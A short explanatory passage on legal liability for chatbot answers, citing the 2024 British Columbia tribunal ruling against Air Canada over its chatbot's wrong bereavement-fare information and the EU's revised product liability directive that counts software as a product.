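Courts can assign liability for a chatbot's answer without deciding whether the prompt or the model caused it. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he brought a claim to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay, because a company is responsible for the information on its own website.

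The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer and the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can dispute how to divide it afterwards.
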